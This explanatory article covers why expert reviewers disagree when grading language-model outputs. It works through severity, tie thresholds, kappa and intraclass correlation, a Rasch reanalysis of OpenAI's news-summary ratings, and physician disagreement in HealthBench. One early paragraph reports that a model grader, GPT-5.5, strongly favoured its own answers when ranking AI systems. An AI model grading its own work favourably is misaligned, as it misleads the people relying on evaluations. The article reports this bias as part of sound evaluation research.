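# When expert reviewers disagree about the same language-model outputs

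## How experts grade model outputs, and how two reviewers can differ

Language models write text in reply to requests, many of which have no single right answer. A news summary, a reply to a patient's question or a legal memo can be good in some ways and bad in others. To measure a model's quality, developers and researchers often hire experts to grade a batch of its outputs using written instructions, then average the grades. This works only if another expert with the same instructions would give similar grades, but experts often grade the same outputs differently.

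Researchers call the people who grade model outputs raters, annotators, judges or labellers. We use "reviewer" here because it is the plainest word. An item is whatever a reviewer grades at one time, which can be an answer, a pair of answers, or an answer together with one criterion.

### Why people still do the grading

A program can grade a multiple-choice test, but open-ended text is harder to grade. According to *Metric Match* (2026), human evaluation became the gold standard for such text because people notice whether it is coherent, factual and appropriate. Human evaluation is also expensive. The paper puts the cost of an oncologist's grading at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each.

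One cheaper substitute for expert review is to hire people without special training, which is fine for labelling simple images. But *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that they cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the choice of reviewers matters in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of model answers. Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups still reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The result therefore depends on who does the grading, though this does not prove that the experts were right.

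The other substitute is a model grader, a language model that grades in place of a person. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared answers from several AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one, and leading models then did the same task. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about the best system but ranked the others differently. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Measured against the specialists' ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267, and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, scored −0.200.

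Expert grades are still the reference for testing model graders. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes human judgment as having had this role from the start. If experts disagree, there is more than one reference to choose from.

### Three ways to ask for a grade

On a rating scale, the reviewer gives each output a number, say from 1 to 5, for its overall quality or for one quality such as accuracy. Numbers are easy to average, but no objective standard defines a 4. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, note that people use the scale differently, so an average rating reflects the reviewers' habits as well as the quality of the items.

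A rubric criterion replaces the number with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply tells the patient to seek emergency care. The reviewer marks the criterion met or unmet, and the marks add up to a score. Some forms allow a third mark, "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) observe in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that people typically use it when the criterion itself is ambiguous for the item. An analyst can drop those marks, count them as unmet or keep them as a third category, and each option measures a different kind of agreement between two graders.

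In a comparison, the reviewer sees two outputs written for the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and its win-or-tie rate also counts the ties. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model graders and found that authors almost never presented their handling of ties as a deliberate choice.

Comparisons fix part of the problem with ratings, because a harsh reviewer is harsh to both outputs and the harshness cancels. Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, both rate and compare the same 150 works. They converted each expert's answers into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no common order to 1 for a unanimous one. Kendall's W was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. These were paintings and not model outputs, but the people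 and the items stayed the same, so the format may well explain the difference. However, comparisons only show which output is better, not how good either one is, so two dreadful answers can produce the same verdict as two excellent ones.

### What can differ between two reviewers

*Severity* is a reviewer's consistent tendency to score lower than others on the same items, and leniency is the opposite. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that two models of identical quality can receive different ratings only because one reviewer is harsher. With a yes-or-no rubric, a severe reviewer marks a smaller share of criteria as met. Detecting severity requires *overlap*, meaning items graded by more than one reviewer, because without it low scores could reflect either a harsh reviewer or a weak batch of answers.

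Reviewers also differ in their *use of the scale*. Some stay near the middle, such as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's example of someone who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Others give scores at the ends. These habits can shrink or stretch the gap between a good model's scores and a poor one's without changing the reviewer's average.

In comparisons, the counterpart of strictness is the *tie threshold*, which is how large a difference a reviewer must see before naming a winner. Two reviewers can notice the same slight advantage in the same answer, and one names a winner while the other calls a tie. A higher threshold tends to raise the *tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which a reviewer names no winner, but the tie rate also depends on how closely matched the models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where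 visitors choose between two models' answers. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with plenty of votes and 21.1% among closely matched pairs. A reviewer with many ties may therefore have a high threshold, or may have been given more closely matched models. Statistical models of comparisons can include a separate parameter for the threshold, but they too require reviewers who judged the same pairs.

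Some disagreement remains after correcting for all of these habits, because it depends on the item. This is called *reviewer-by-item disagreement*. In an example from *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved the problem of finding every positive integer k for which 2k³ has exactly 2k divisors. Two people compared the solutions, and one called GLM-5's more verbose while the other called Gemini's more verbose. Petrov and colleagues found padding in both. GLM-5 restated the problem and gave one quantity three different names, while Gemini surrounded a routine step with filler sentences. The two readers objected to different kinds of padding and neither was stricter, so correcting for severity would not reconcile them.

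The same two readers also disagreed about which proof was more insightful and which was more conceptually complex. On both questions, one called it a tie and the other picked Gemini's proof. The reader who called a tie may need a bigger difference before naming a winner, or the two may have different ideas of insight. One pair of proofs can't settle which, but many pairs might, if one reader kept calling ties where the other named winners.

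Finally, reviewers can disagree with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, define self-reliability as a grader's agreement with itself over repeated runs under the same settings, and report that existing benchmarks contain no such data for their human grades. Such data is not hard to collect. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed people some pairs a second time, after a substantial delay and with the two responses in reverse order, and also mixed in pairs of identical responses. Without such repeats, a moment's inattention is mistaken for reviewer-by-item disagreement.

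### Five answers and a two-point gap

Suppose reviewers A and B rate the same five answers from 0 to 10. A gives 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6. B gives 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4. Their averages are 7.6 and 5.6, and B is exactly two points lower every time. This is severity with nothing else mixed in. (Or it is leniency on A's part. Nothing in the ten numbers tells us who has the right level.)

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, the highest possible, because correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and a constant gap between reviewers doesn't affect that. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve people rated the same items on three scales, rejected correlation as a measure of reliability because it ignores such shifts in level. *Exact agreement*, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same grade, is 0. This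 measure is equally crude, since it would also be 0 if the gap were only half a point, or if the reviewers ranked the answers in opposite orders and never gave the same grade.

The *intraclass correlation* sits between these extremes. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the items. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write the score that reviewer *j* gives item *i* as a sum:

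$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall mean, *r* is how far the item lies above or below it, *c* is the reviewer's steady shift (severity, when negative) and *v* is everything left over. Writing σ² for the variance of each part, the absolute form of the measure is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

In the example, the variance between answers is 1.3, the variance of either reviewer's five scores. The variance between reviewers, whose averages are 7.6 and 5.6, is 2, and there is no residual variance. The absolute intraclass correlation is therefore 1.3 / 3.3, or 0.39. A second form, called consistency, omits the variance between reviewers from the denominator, so it is 1.3 / 1.3, or 1. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both forms when there is a systematic difference between reviewers, and they treat a consistency value well above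 the absolute one as a sign of such a difference.

The value of 0.39 depends on how much the answers vary, as well as on the reviewers. If the answers were more varied, A might score them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, with B again scoring each one two points lower. The variance between answers would rise to 10, and the absolute intraclass correlation would rise to 10 / 12, or 0.83, although the reviewers would be exactly as far apart as before. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* distinguishes reliability, which is the ability to tell items apart, from agreement, which is how nearly identical the scores are. People often merge the two, but intraclass correlation measures reliability. It also cannot separate reviewer-by-item disagreement from a reviewer's inconsistency, because the leftover term *v* contains both.

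The two-point gap does not affect the choice of the best of the five answers, since A and B put them in the same order. It matters a great deal if the pass mark is 7, because A passes four answers and B passes one. It would matter even more if A had graded one model's answers and B another's, because two equally good models would then appear two points apart. Averaging the two reviewers' scores gives 6.6, a level that neither of them used, and the uncertainty of that average depends on the number of reviewers as well as the number of answers.

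A third reviewer, C, might score the same answers 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7. C's average is 7.6, the same as A's, so C is no more severe than A. But C scores the best answer only one point above the worst, compared with three points for A. Checking only the reviewers' averages would miss this difference.

### One hundred comparisons and two tie rates

Suppose A and B compare the outputs of models X and Y on the same 100 requests. A records 50 wins for X, 10 ties and 40 losses. B records 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses. The table compares their verdicts on each pair of outputs.

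| A's verdict | B: X wins | B: tie | B: X loses | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | 28 | 18 | 4 | 50 |
| Tie | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| X loses | 1 | 24 | 15 | 40 |
| B's total | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

If a win counts 1, a tie one half and a loss 0, X's mean score is 0.55 with either reviewer, because this score depends only on the margin of wins over losses, which is 10 in both records. Other summaries differ between the reviewers. X's win rate is 50% with A and 30% with B, while its win-or-tie rate is 60% with A and 80% with B. Someone could make X look better by quoting A's win rate and B's win-or-tie rate. Dropping ties, another common practice, gives X 56% of A's decided pairs and 60% of B's.

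The reviewers gave the same verdict on 51 of the 100 pairs (28 + 8 + 15), so exact agreement is 51%. In 42 of the 49 disagreements, A named a winner and B called a tie, as would happen if B had a higher tie threshold, meaning B required a larger difference before naming a winner. If that were the only difference between the reviewers, B would have called a tie on all ten of A's ties and would never have named the opposite winner. But B named a winner on two of those ten, and the reviewers picked opposite winners on five other pairs. Those seven pairs need a different explanation, either reviewer-by-item disagreement or a lapse by one of the reviewers.

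In the table, B called ties on 18 of the 50 comparisons A scored as wins for X, but on 24 of the 40 A scored as losses. X's wins may have been clearer than its losses, or B may favor X's style, in which case the matching mean scores are partly luck. The counts fit both explanations, and only reading the outputs could help to choose between them.

*Kappa* is the usual correction for agreement that could arise by chance. It begins with the agreement one would expect if the reviewers kept their overall frequencies but matched them to pairs at random. Both would say "win" with probability 0.5 × 0.3, both "tie" with 0.1 × 0.5 and both "loss" with 0.4 × 0.2, which adds up to 0.28. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

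$$\kappa = \frac{0.51 - 0.28}{1 - 0.28} = 0.32$$

With tie rates of 10% and 50%, the reviewers could have agreed on at most 60 pairs, however similar their views, and the highest possible kappa was 0.44. Their 0.32 is therefore a better result than it looks by itself. Ordinary kappa also treats a tie against a win as just as serious as a win against a loss. A weighted kappa that counts the tie as half a disagreement gives 0.43.

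On the 48 pairs where both reviewers named a winner, they chose the same one 43 times, or about 90%. This is the most encouraging figure in the example but also the easiest to misuse, because it leaves out more than half of the pairs, probably the closest ones. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly note that when graders may abstain, dropping the abstentions measures performance only on the cases where both sides gave a judgment.

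Kappa has its own problems, which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate with yes-or-no grades in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Two reviewers who agree on 85 of 100 items get a kappa of 0.70 if each says yes about half the time, but 0.32 if they say yes to 85 and 90 items. Kappa can even rise as the reviewers' rates of saying yes diverge. With agreement fixed at 60%, it is 0.13 for reviewers who say yes to 60 and 70 items, and 0.26 for reviewers who say yes to 60 and 30. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports a more basic objection, that kappa is calculated as if reviewers were always guessing. When two experts pass most answers because most are good, much of their agreement is counted as chance. Without the table of counts, a reader can't tell whether a kappa of 0.32 reflects very different tie rates, lopsided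 grades or real disagreement.

Ties cause a further problem when an analyst has to combine several reviewers' grades into one verdict. Jha found that the two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so on about half the dataset the "expert verdict" depends on how the analyst resolves splits. When Jha called every split a tie, the expert and crowd verdicts named opposite winners on 2.5% of the 10,461 comparisons. With the same grades, but a rule that favoured the first answer, then the second, then a tie, they named opposite winners on 29.8%.

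Real reviewers' tie rates can be closer together than A's and B's. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports an audit in which three people labelled the same 100 pairs and called 53, 41 and 48 of them ties. Any two of them agreed well, with kappas between 0.67 and 0.77. Their form offered two kinds of tie, "both are equally good" and "both are equally bad". The people with 53 and 41 ties each rated 23 pairs equally good, but the first rated 30 equally bad and the second 18, which accounts for the whole difference in their tie counts.

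## Strict and lenient reviewers: fifteen people rating OpenAI's news summaries

The imaginary reviewers A and B graded all the same answers, but real reviewers often grade mostly different items, so estimating their severity takes a statistical model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted one to ratings that OpenAI collected in 2020 for news summaries. Google's T5 had the best raw average of any language model in that data. After the adjustment for reviewer severity, two of OpenAI's own models ranked above it.

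The ratings come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. People picked the better of two summaries, a second model learned to predict their picks, and the researchers then trained the summariser to write summaries that the second model scored highly. To see whether this also helped with news, they had people rate summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

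The summaries came from 19 sources. One was the human-written highlights published with each article, and another was the article's first three sentences. The rest were T5 and versions of OpenAI's models that differed in size, training and sampling settings.

The 15 reviewers were contractors trained for the task, not professionals in a particular field. OpenAI hired its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. They practised on a shared set of comparisons, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with its researchers. Such training does little to even out how strict reviewers are, because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can still prefer the same summary in a comparison.

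For the news summaries, reviewers gave four scores from 1 to 7, for coverage of the article's important points, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The instructions described scores of 1, 4 and 7. An overall 4, for example, meant an okay summary that "could be significantly improved". The instructions mostly left the scores in between to the reviewer, but any unsupported statement, however small, limited accuracy to 5 at most. A sample record in OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the guide to the published data, gives an example. The reviewer queried a human-written summary's claim that Newcastle United were 13th in the table, which was not in the article, and gave the summary 5 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 3 overall and 2 for coherence.

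These are the raw results for six of the sources, from Stiennon and colleagues:

| Source of the summaries | Average length (characters) | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Larger human-feedback model | 175 | 5.25 |
| Smaller human-feedback model | 166 | 4.86 |

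The two models trained on human feedback wrote much shorter summaries than the others, and Stiennon and colleagues thought this had lowered their scores. Among the larger model's summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with an overall score 0.87 points higher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish offer a different explanation, that harsh reviewers rated these models.

### Agreement when most grades are sevens

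The reanalysis covers 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles, where each rating is one reviewer's four scores for one summary. Most summaries had a single reviewer, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on the 371 that had at least two. They used a kappa that weights disagreements by their squared size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy.

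The paper attributes these low figures to skewed scores. Most reviewers rarely used the lower end of the scale and gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Kappa counts much of the agreement on such a common score as chance, as it does when experts pass most answers.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests a system for extracting legal issues from court judgments, reports an extreme case. Two sets of scores for 28 issues matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. This could happen if one grader gave the top mark to 24 issues and the other to 26, and they never marked down the same one. They would agree on 22, but chance alone would produce 22.6 agreements, so kappa would be slightly negative. On another measure in the same paper, where the values were well spread out, the weighted kappas were 0.85 and 0.91.

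For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for test sets that are skewed by design and reports raw agreement along with two coefficients meant to handle skew better. But raw agreement has the opposite fault, since two people who give every summary a 7 without reading it will agree perfectly.

Skew can't fully explain the OpenAI reviewers' results. Their accuracy scores matched in 68.5% of pairs but were at least two points apart in 22.6%. The cap at 5 probably contributes to these gaps. If only one of two equally strict reviewers spots a small unsupported detail, their scores can be 5 and 7.

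### How the Rasch model separates severity from quality

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the *many-facet Rasch model*, which educational testers developed for exams marked by people. It gives the odds that a reviewer chooses a grade over the one just below it:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

*P* with the subscript *k* is the probability that reviewer *j* gives summary *n* the grade *k* on criterion *i*. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good scores on it are rare, and ρ is the reviewer's severity. τ is the threshold for moving up from grade *k* − 1 to grade *k*, and each reviewer has their own set of thresholds. All four terms are in logits, the units of log-odds.

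Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is 0.3. For a reviewer of average severity, with ρ = 0, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.5. The odds are about 1.65 to 1, so if this reviewer gives a 5 or a 6, the probability that it is a 6 is 0.62. For a strict reviewer with ρ = 1, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. For a lenient reviewer with ρ = −1, the probability is 0.82.

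Quality and severity appear in the model only as a difference, θ − ρ, so separating them requires some summaries to be graded by more than one reviewer. When two reviewers grade the same summary on the same criterion, θ and δ are the same for both, so any consistent difference between their grades must come from ρ and τ. Once the strict reviewers' ρ is known, the model can adjust their other grades upward.

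Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that most of the reviewers, labelled R01 to R15, had severities near zero. Relative to the group, R02, R06 and R08 were consistently lenient, and R04, R10 and R12 were mostly strict. The three strict reviewers were also the ones whose grades didn't cluster at 7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that the others may have been unable to distinguish the levels of the scale. If so, the strict reviewers could have been the most careful graders.

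### Reviewers who stay near the middle

Severity alone can't describe a reviewer who gives middling grades to good and bad summaries alike, so the thresholds differ from one reviewer to the next. A reviewer whose thresholds are far apart gives a high or low grade only when a summary is very good or very bad.

Two equally severe reviewers, D and E, could use a three-point scale differently. Suppose D's two thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, and E's are −2 and 2. For a fairly good summary, with θ − δ − ρ = 1, the equation gives D a 57% chance of choosing the top grade and a 35% chance of choosing the middle one. E's chances are 26% and 71%. For a fairly poor summary, at −1, D has a 57% chance of choosing the bottom grade and E has a 26% chance. D's average scores for the two summaries are 1.0 point apart and E's are 0.45 apart, so an improvement in the language model would raise E's average score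 less than half as much as D's.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure how much a reviewer favors the middle of the scale by the standard deviation of the reviewer's thresholds, where a larger value means more use of the middle. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but the relationship is correct in the rest of the analysis. R10, who was strict, also tended to stay in the middle, with very large values for many of the 19 sources. The two habits are hard to tell apart when most of the summaries are good, because a reviewer who avoids the top of the scale then looks strict.

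These estimates are based on little data. Divided evenly, 6,312 ratings would give each reviewer about 22 summaries from each source, and the Rasch model estimates one severity and six thresholds from these. Low grades are so rare that the lower thresholds may depend on two or three summaries. The paper warns that many of the more unusual values come from small samples.

### What the adjustment did to the ranking

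Among the language models, T5 had the highest raw average over all four criteria, followed by OpenAI's news-trained model and then the larger human-feedback model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a *partial credit model*, which is similar to the Rasch model above but has no terms for reviewers. This moved the larger human-feedback model up to second. In the full model, which includes reviewers, both human-feedback models ranked above T5, the news-trained model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources had looked good only because lenient reviewers scored them, and others had looked bad because their reviewers were harsh.

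The ranking had already begun to change in the same direction at the middle step, under the partial credit model, which has no information about which reviewers were strict. Part of the change must therefore come from something other than adjusting for strictness, perhaps from replacing averages with log-odds.

The last step also changed more than one thing. The partial credit model has separate thresholds for each criterion, but the full model gives each reviewer one set for all four. The full model therefore assumes that each reviewer uses a 6 the same way for accuracy as for coherence. They probably don't, because the cap at 5 leaves so little use for a 6 in accuracy that the instructions referred confused reviewers to a list of common questions.

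### Do the adjusted scores share a scale?

The bigger problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model 19 times, once for each source, and then compared average quality across the fits. Adding 1 to every θ and every ρ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so each fit needs a convention for where zero is, and the paper doesn't say which one they used.

One common convention sets the average severity to zero. Suppose reviewers A, B and C have true severities of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. A and B grade one source, B and C grade another, and both sources have a true quality of 1. Fitting each source separately sets A and B's average severity of 0.2 to zero, so the first source's estimated quality is 0.8. It also sets B and C's average of 0.6 to zero, so the second source's estimated quality is 0.4. The second source looks worse only because its reviewers were harsher, which is the error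 the adjustment was meant to remove. Fitting both sources together would avoid this error, because B's severity would have to be the same for both.

Another convention sets the average quality to zero. Every source would then have the same average, and there would be no ranking at all.

Separate fits can work in one situation, when the same people grade every source but in different proportions. The reviewers' average severity is then the same in each fit, and the adjustment can correct for one source getting more than its share of strict grades. But the paper's plot of reviewer profiles uses larger points for people who graded more sources, which implies that the sources did not all have the same reviewers.

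The separate fits also lose most of the overlap between reviewers. The 371 summaries with two or more reviewers average about 20 for each of the 19 sources, and those 20 have to connect up to 15 people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also count reviewers as overlapping when they grade different summaries of the same article, but a fit to a single source can't use that overlap because it has at most one summary of each article.

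They did try a joint version with an extra term for the source, but could not estimate it, probably because each summary belongs to only one source. Raising a source's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount therefore doesn't change the predictions. The extra term isn't necessary, because one could fit all the summaries together using the original equation and then average θ within each source, but the paper reports no such fit.

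*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) dealt with the same problem in the grades 12 people had given to language learners' essays. For each aspect of writing, it fitted a single model to all 12 people's grades. It then calculated a "fair average" for each learner, which is the score expected from a reviewer of average severity. An advantage of this score is that it is in the units of the original scale.

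Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries together, which put all 16 systems that wrote the summaries on one scale. They fitted the model graders' ratings separately, but compared the two groups of graders mainly through correlations, which do not depend on where each scale's zero is. They also fitted all the ratings together as a check, and their conclusions held.

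If the fits must be separate, their scales need a link before they can be compared. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had one scale of hateful speech from people's ratings and another from language models' ratings. They shifted one scale so that a survey question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both, then compared the two. For the OpenAI data, the reviewers would be the natural link if each were equally strict with every source, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same reviewer's severity varied by source.

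Some of that variation must be noise, some may come from the shifting zero, and some could be *reviewer-by-model disagreement*, in which reviewers differ in how much they favour one language model over another. A reviewer who cares a lot about coverage would mark down the short human-feedback summaries in particular. This opinion is indistinguishable from general harshness in a fit with only those summaries, so the adjustment would remove it as if it were a bias.

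### How much depends on R10

R10 matters most for the model that drew the most attention because of the adjustment. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the larger human-feedback model's reviewers, including R10, were severe and kept to the middle of the scale. Leaving R10 out would show whether the ranking stays the same, but they do not report doing this. They point out that in large testing companies one unusual marker has little effect among many well-trained ones, but R10 is one of only 15 reviewers here.

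T5's raw overall average was 0.67 points above the larger human-feedback model's. Suppose R10 scored everything two points lower than the other reviewers, who were all equally strict. For that strictness to produce the whole gap, R10's share of the grades would have to be about 33 percentage points higher for the human-feedback model than for T5. For the smaller human-feedback model, which was 1.06 points behind T5, the difference in shares would have to be 53 points.

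Differences that large seem unlikely. According to the paper, most reviewers who graded an article graded all 19 summaries of it. When they do, a strict reviewer lowers the scores of all the sources together, and the raw ranking is already fair. Tests of machine translation with professional translators also show that arranging this in advance can prevent severity bias. But 6,312 ratings for 639 articles is only about ten per article, so at most about half of the articles can have had all 19 summaries graded. Some imbalance between the sources is therefore possible.

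Every published record includes a code for the reviewer and the name of the source, so a table of how many grades each reviewer gave each source would show whether the human-feedback models had harsher reviewers. Until someone publishes that table, or a joint fit, the new ranking is weak evidence that the human-feedback models were better than T5. There is stronger evidence that R10 graded differently from the others, because the difference appears in the raw distribution of scores as well as in many of the separate fits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept and suggest using such estimates to give reviewers feedback, which does not require the sources to share a scale.

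### When such models can be trusted

Even a joint fit would depend on assumptions about how people grade. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists several common in this family of models, including that each reviewer is equally severe with everything they grade and that the order of grading makes no difference. Many versions also assume that quality follows a normal distribution, although real distributions can be lopsided or have several peaks.

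Stiennon and colleagues worried that their contractors' standards might drift over time. In most batches of Reddit comparisons, they included pairs that matched a baseline model's summary against a human-written one, and checked how often people preferred each. The preference stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the contractors' taste was stable, but comparisons can't show how strict the contractors were.

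The Rasch model also treats a reviewer's four scores for a summary as independent once it accounts for quality, difficulty and severity, but the instructions said that the overall score could reflect the other three. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked for remaining correlations between the scores and found a notable one for only one of the 19 sources, though they add that four criteria are too few for a firm test.

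In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the wider family of models that includes the Rasch model. They compared four estimation methods on benchmark results simulated under 18,000 conditions, where the true values were known. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few language models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. The simulations included no human reviewers, so the results don't carry over directly to the OpenAI summaries. But the same kind of simulation would be a good test of the reanalysis. One could invent 19 sources of known quality, give them to 15 reviewers in the same pattern as the real data, and see how often separate fits recover the right order.

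## Disagreement on single answers: physicians grading HealthBench

Most of OpenAI's news summaries had only one reviewer, which made it hard to measure how strict each reviewer was. OpenAI later published a much larger set of expert grades, in which at least two physicians graded each item yes or no. Differences in strictness explain very little of their disagreement.

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well language models handle health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries positive or negative points. A response might earn points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose them for recommending a dangerous dose. A model normally grades the responses, and OpenAI collected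 physicians' grades to check the model's grading.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no grades from 186 physicians. The grades cover 29,511 items, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Of these items, 94.1% had exactly two graders, and none had more than five. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their grades and disagreed on 22.5% of the items. The items use only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. Physicians might agree more or less often on HealthBench's thousands of other criteria.

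When two physicians disagree on a grade, there is no majority to settle it, which is a problem for anyone who reuses the grades as an answer key. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of benchmarks for maternal, newborn and reproductive health, includes 6,853 of the graded items so that people can test their own model graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) dropped tied items before drawing its sample, so the physicians agreed on all 356 of its two-physician items. A reader who saw only that sample would think physicians almost never disagree.

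Arora and colleagues attributed the disagreement to ambiguity in the criteria, conversations and answers, and to differences in physicians' specialties, risk tolerance, communication style and interpretation of the instructions. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out how much such causes contribute.

### How much severity matters

Borgohain and Mariathas coded a met criterion as 1 and an unmet one as 0, and modelled each grade as a sum:

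$$y = \mu + p + c + e$$

Here μ is the average grade, *p* is the physician's leniency (or severity, when negative), *c* is how easily answers meet the criterion, and *e* is everything else. The variance divided as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% share is easier to interpret as a standard deviation, which is the square root of 0.0043, or about 6.6 percentage points in pass rate. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would pass about 70% of items, and one who was more lenient by the same amount would pass about 84%. If one physician graded all of model X's answers and another graded all of model Y's, two equally good models would typically score about 7 points apart.

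Grading more items would not close that gap. Suppose one physician grades 1,000 items for one model. The remainder is by far the largest part of the variance, but it mostly averages out over 1,000 independent items, leaving an error of about 1.2 points. The physician's severity leaves an error of 6.6 points however many items there are, because the same person gave every grade. Splitting the items equally among all 186 physicians would reduce the error from severity to about half a point. Severity therefore hardly affects an average over all of HealthBench's physicians, but it could be the main source of error for a company that hires one doctor.

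### What the remainder contains

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remainder using two concepts from *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. "Pattern noise" is reviewer-by-item disagreement, and "occasion noise" is a person's inconsistency from one moment to the next. But their model has no term for the item, so the remainder also contains real differences between items. Suppose two physicians grade the same 100 answers on one criterion, and both pass the same 77 and fail the other 23. The physician and the criterion would explain none of the variance, so the remainder would be 100% even though the physicians never disagreed.

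The rate of disagreement gives a better idea of how much of the remainder is noise. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, two physicians grading the same item disagree about 22% of the time. If they passed 77% of items at random, they would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of the time. That gives a kappa of

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.22}{0.354} = 0.38$$

The same figures imply that about 62% of the variance in grades is within items, meaning between physicians who graded the same thing, and 38% is between items. Because grades are 0 or 1, the average variance within an item is half the chance that two physicians disagree, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177.

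The criterion accounts for about 16 of the 38 points between items, and the other 22 come from some answers being better than others. Severity accounts for 2.4 of the 62 points within items. The remaining 81.8% therefore consists of about 22 points of real differences between answers, which a benchmark is supposed to measure, and about 60 points of disagreement and inconsistency. By the same arithmetic, making every physician equally strict would lower the rate of disagreement only from 22% to about 21%. These figures are approximate, partly because a physician who happened to receive weak answers can look severe in a model without a term for the item.

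Borgohain and Mariathas also compare their 2.4% with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 among clinicians who used rating scales in MedHELM, another medical benchmark. They suggest that yes-or-no grades may limit the observable variation. But the two numbers aren't comparable, because 0.43 is the share of variation that comes from the items (higher is better) and 2.4% is the share that comes from the physicians (lower is better). The comparable HealthBench figure is 0.38, so the two groups were about equally consistent.

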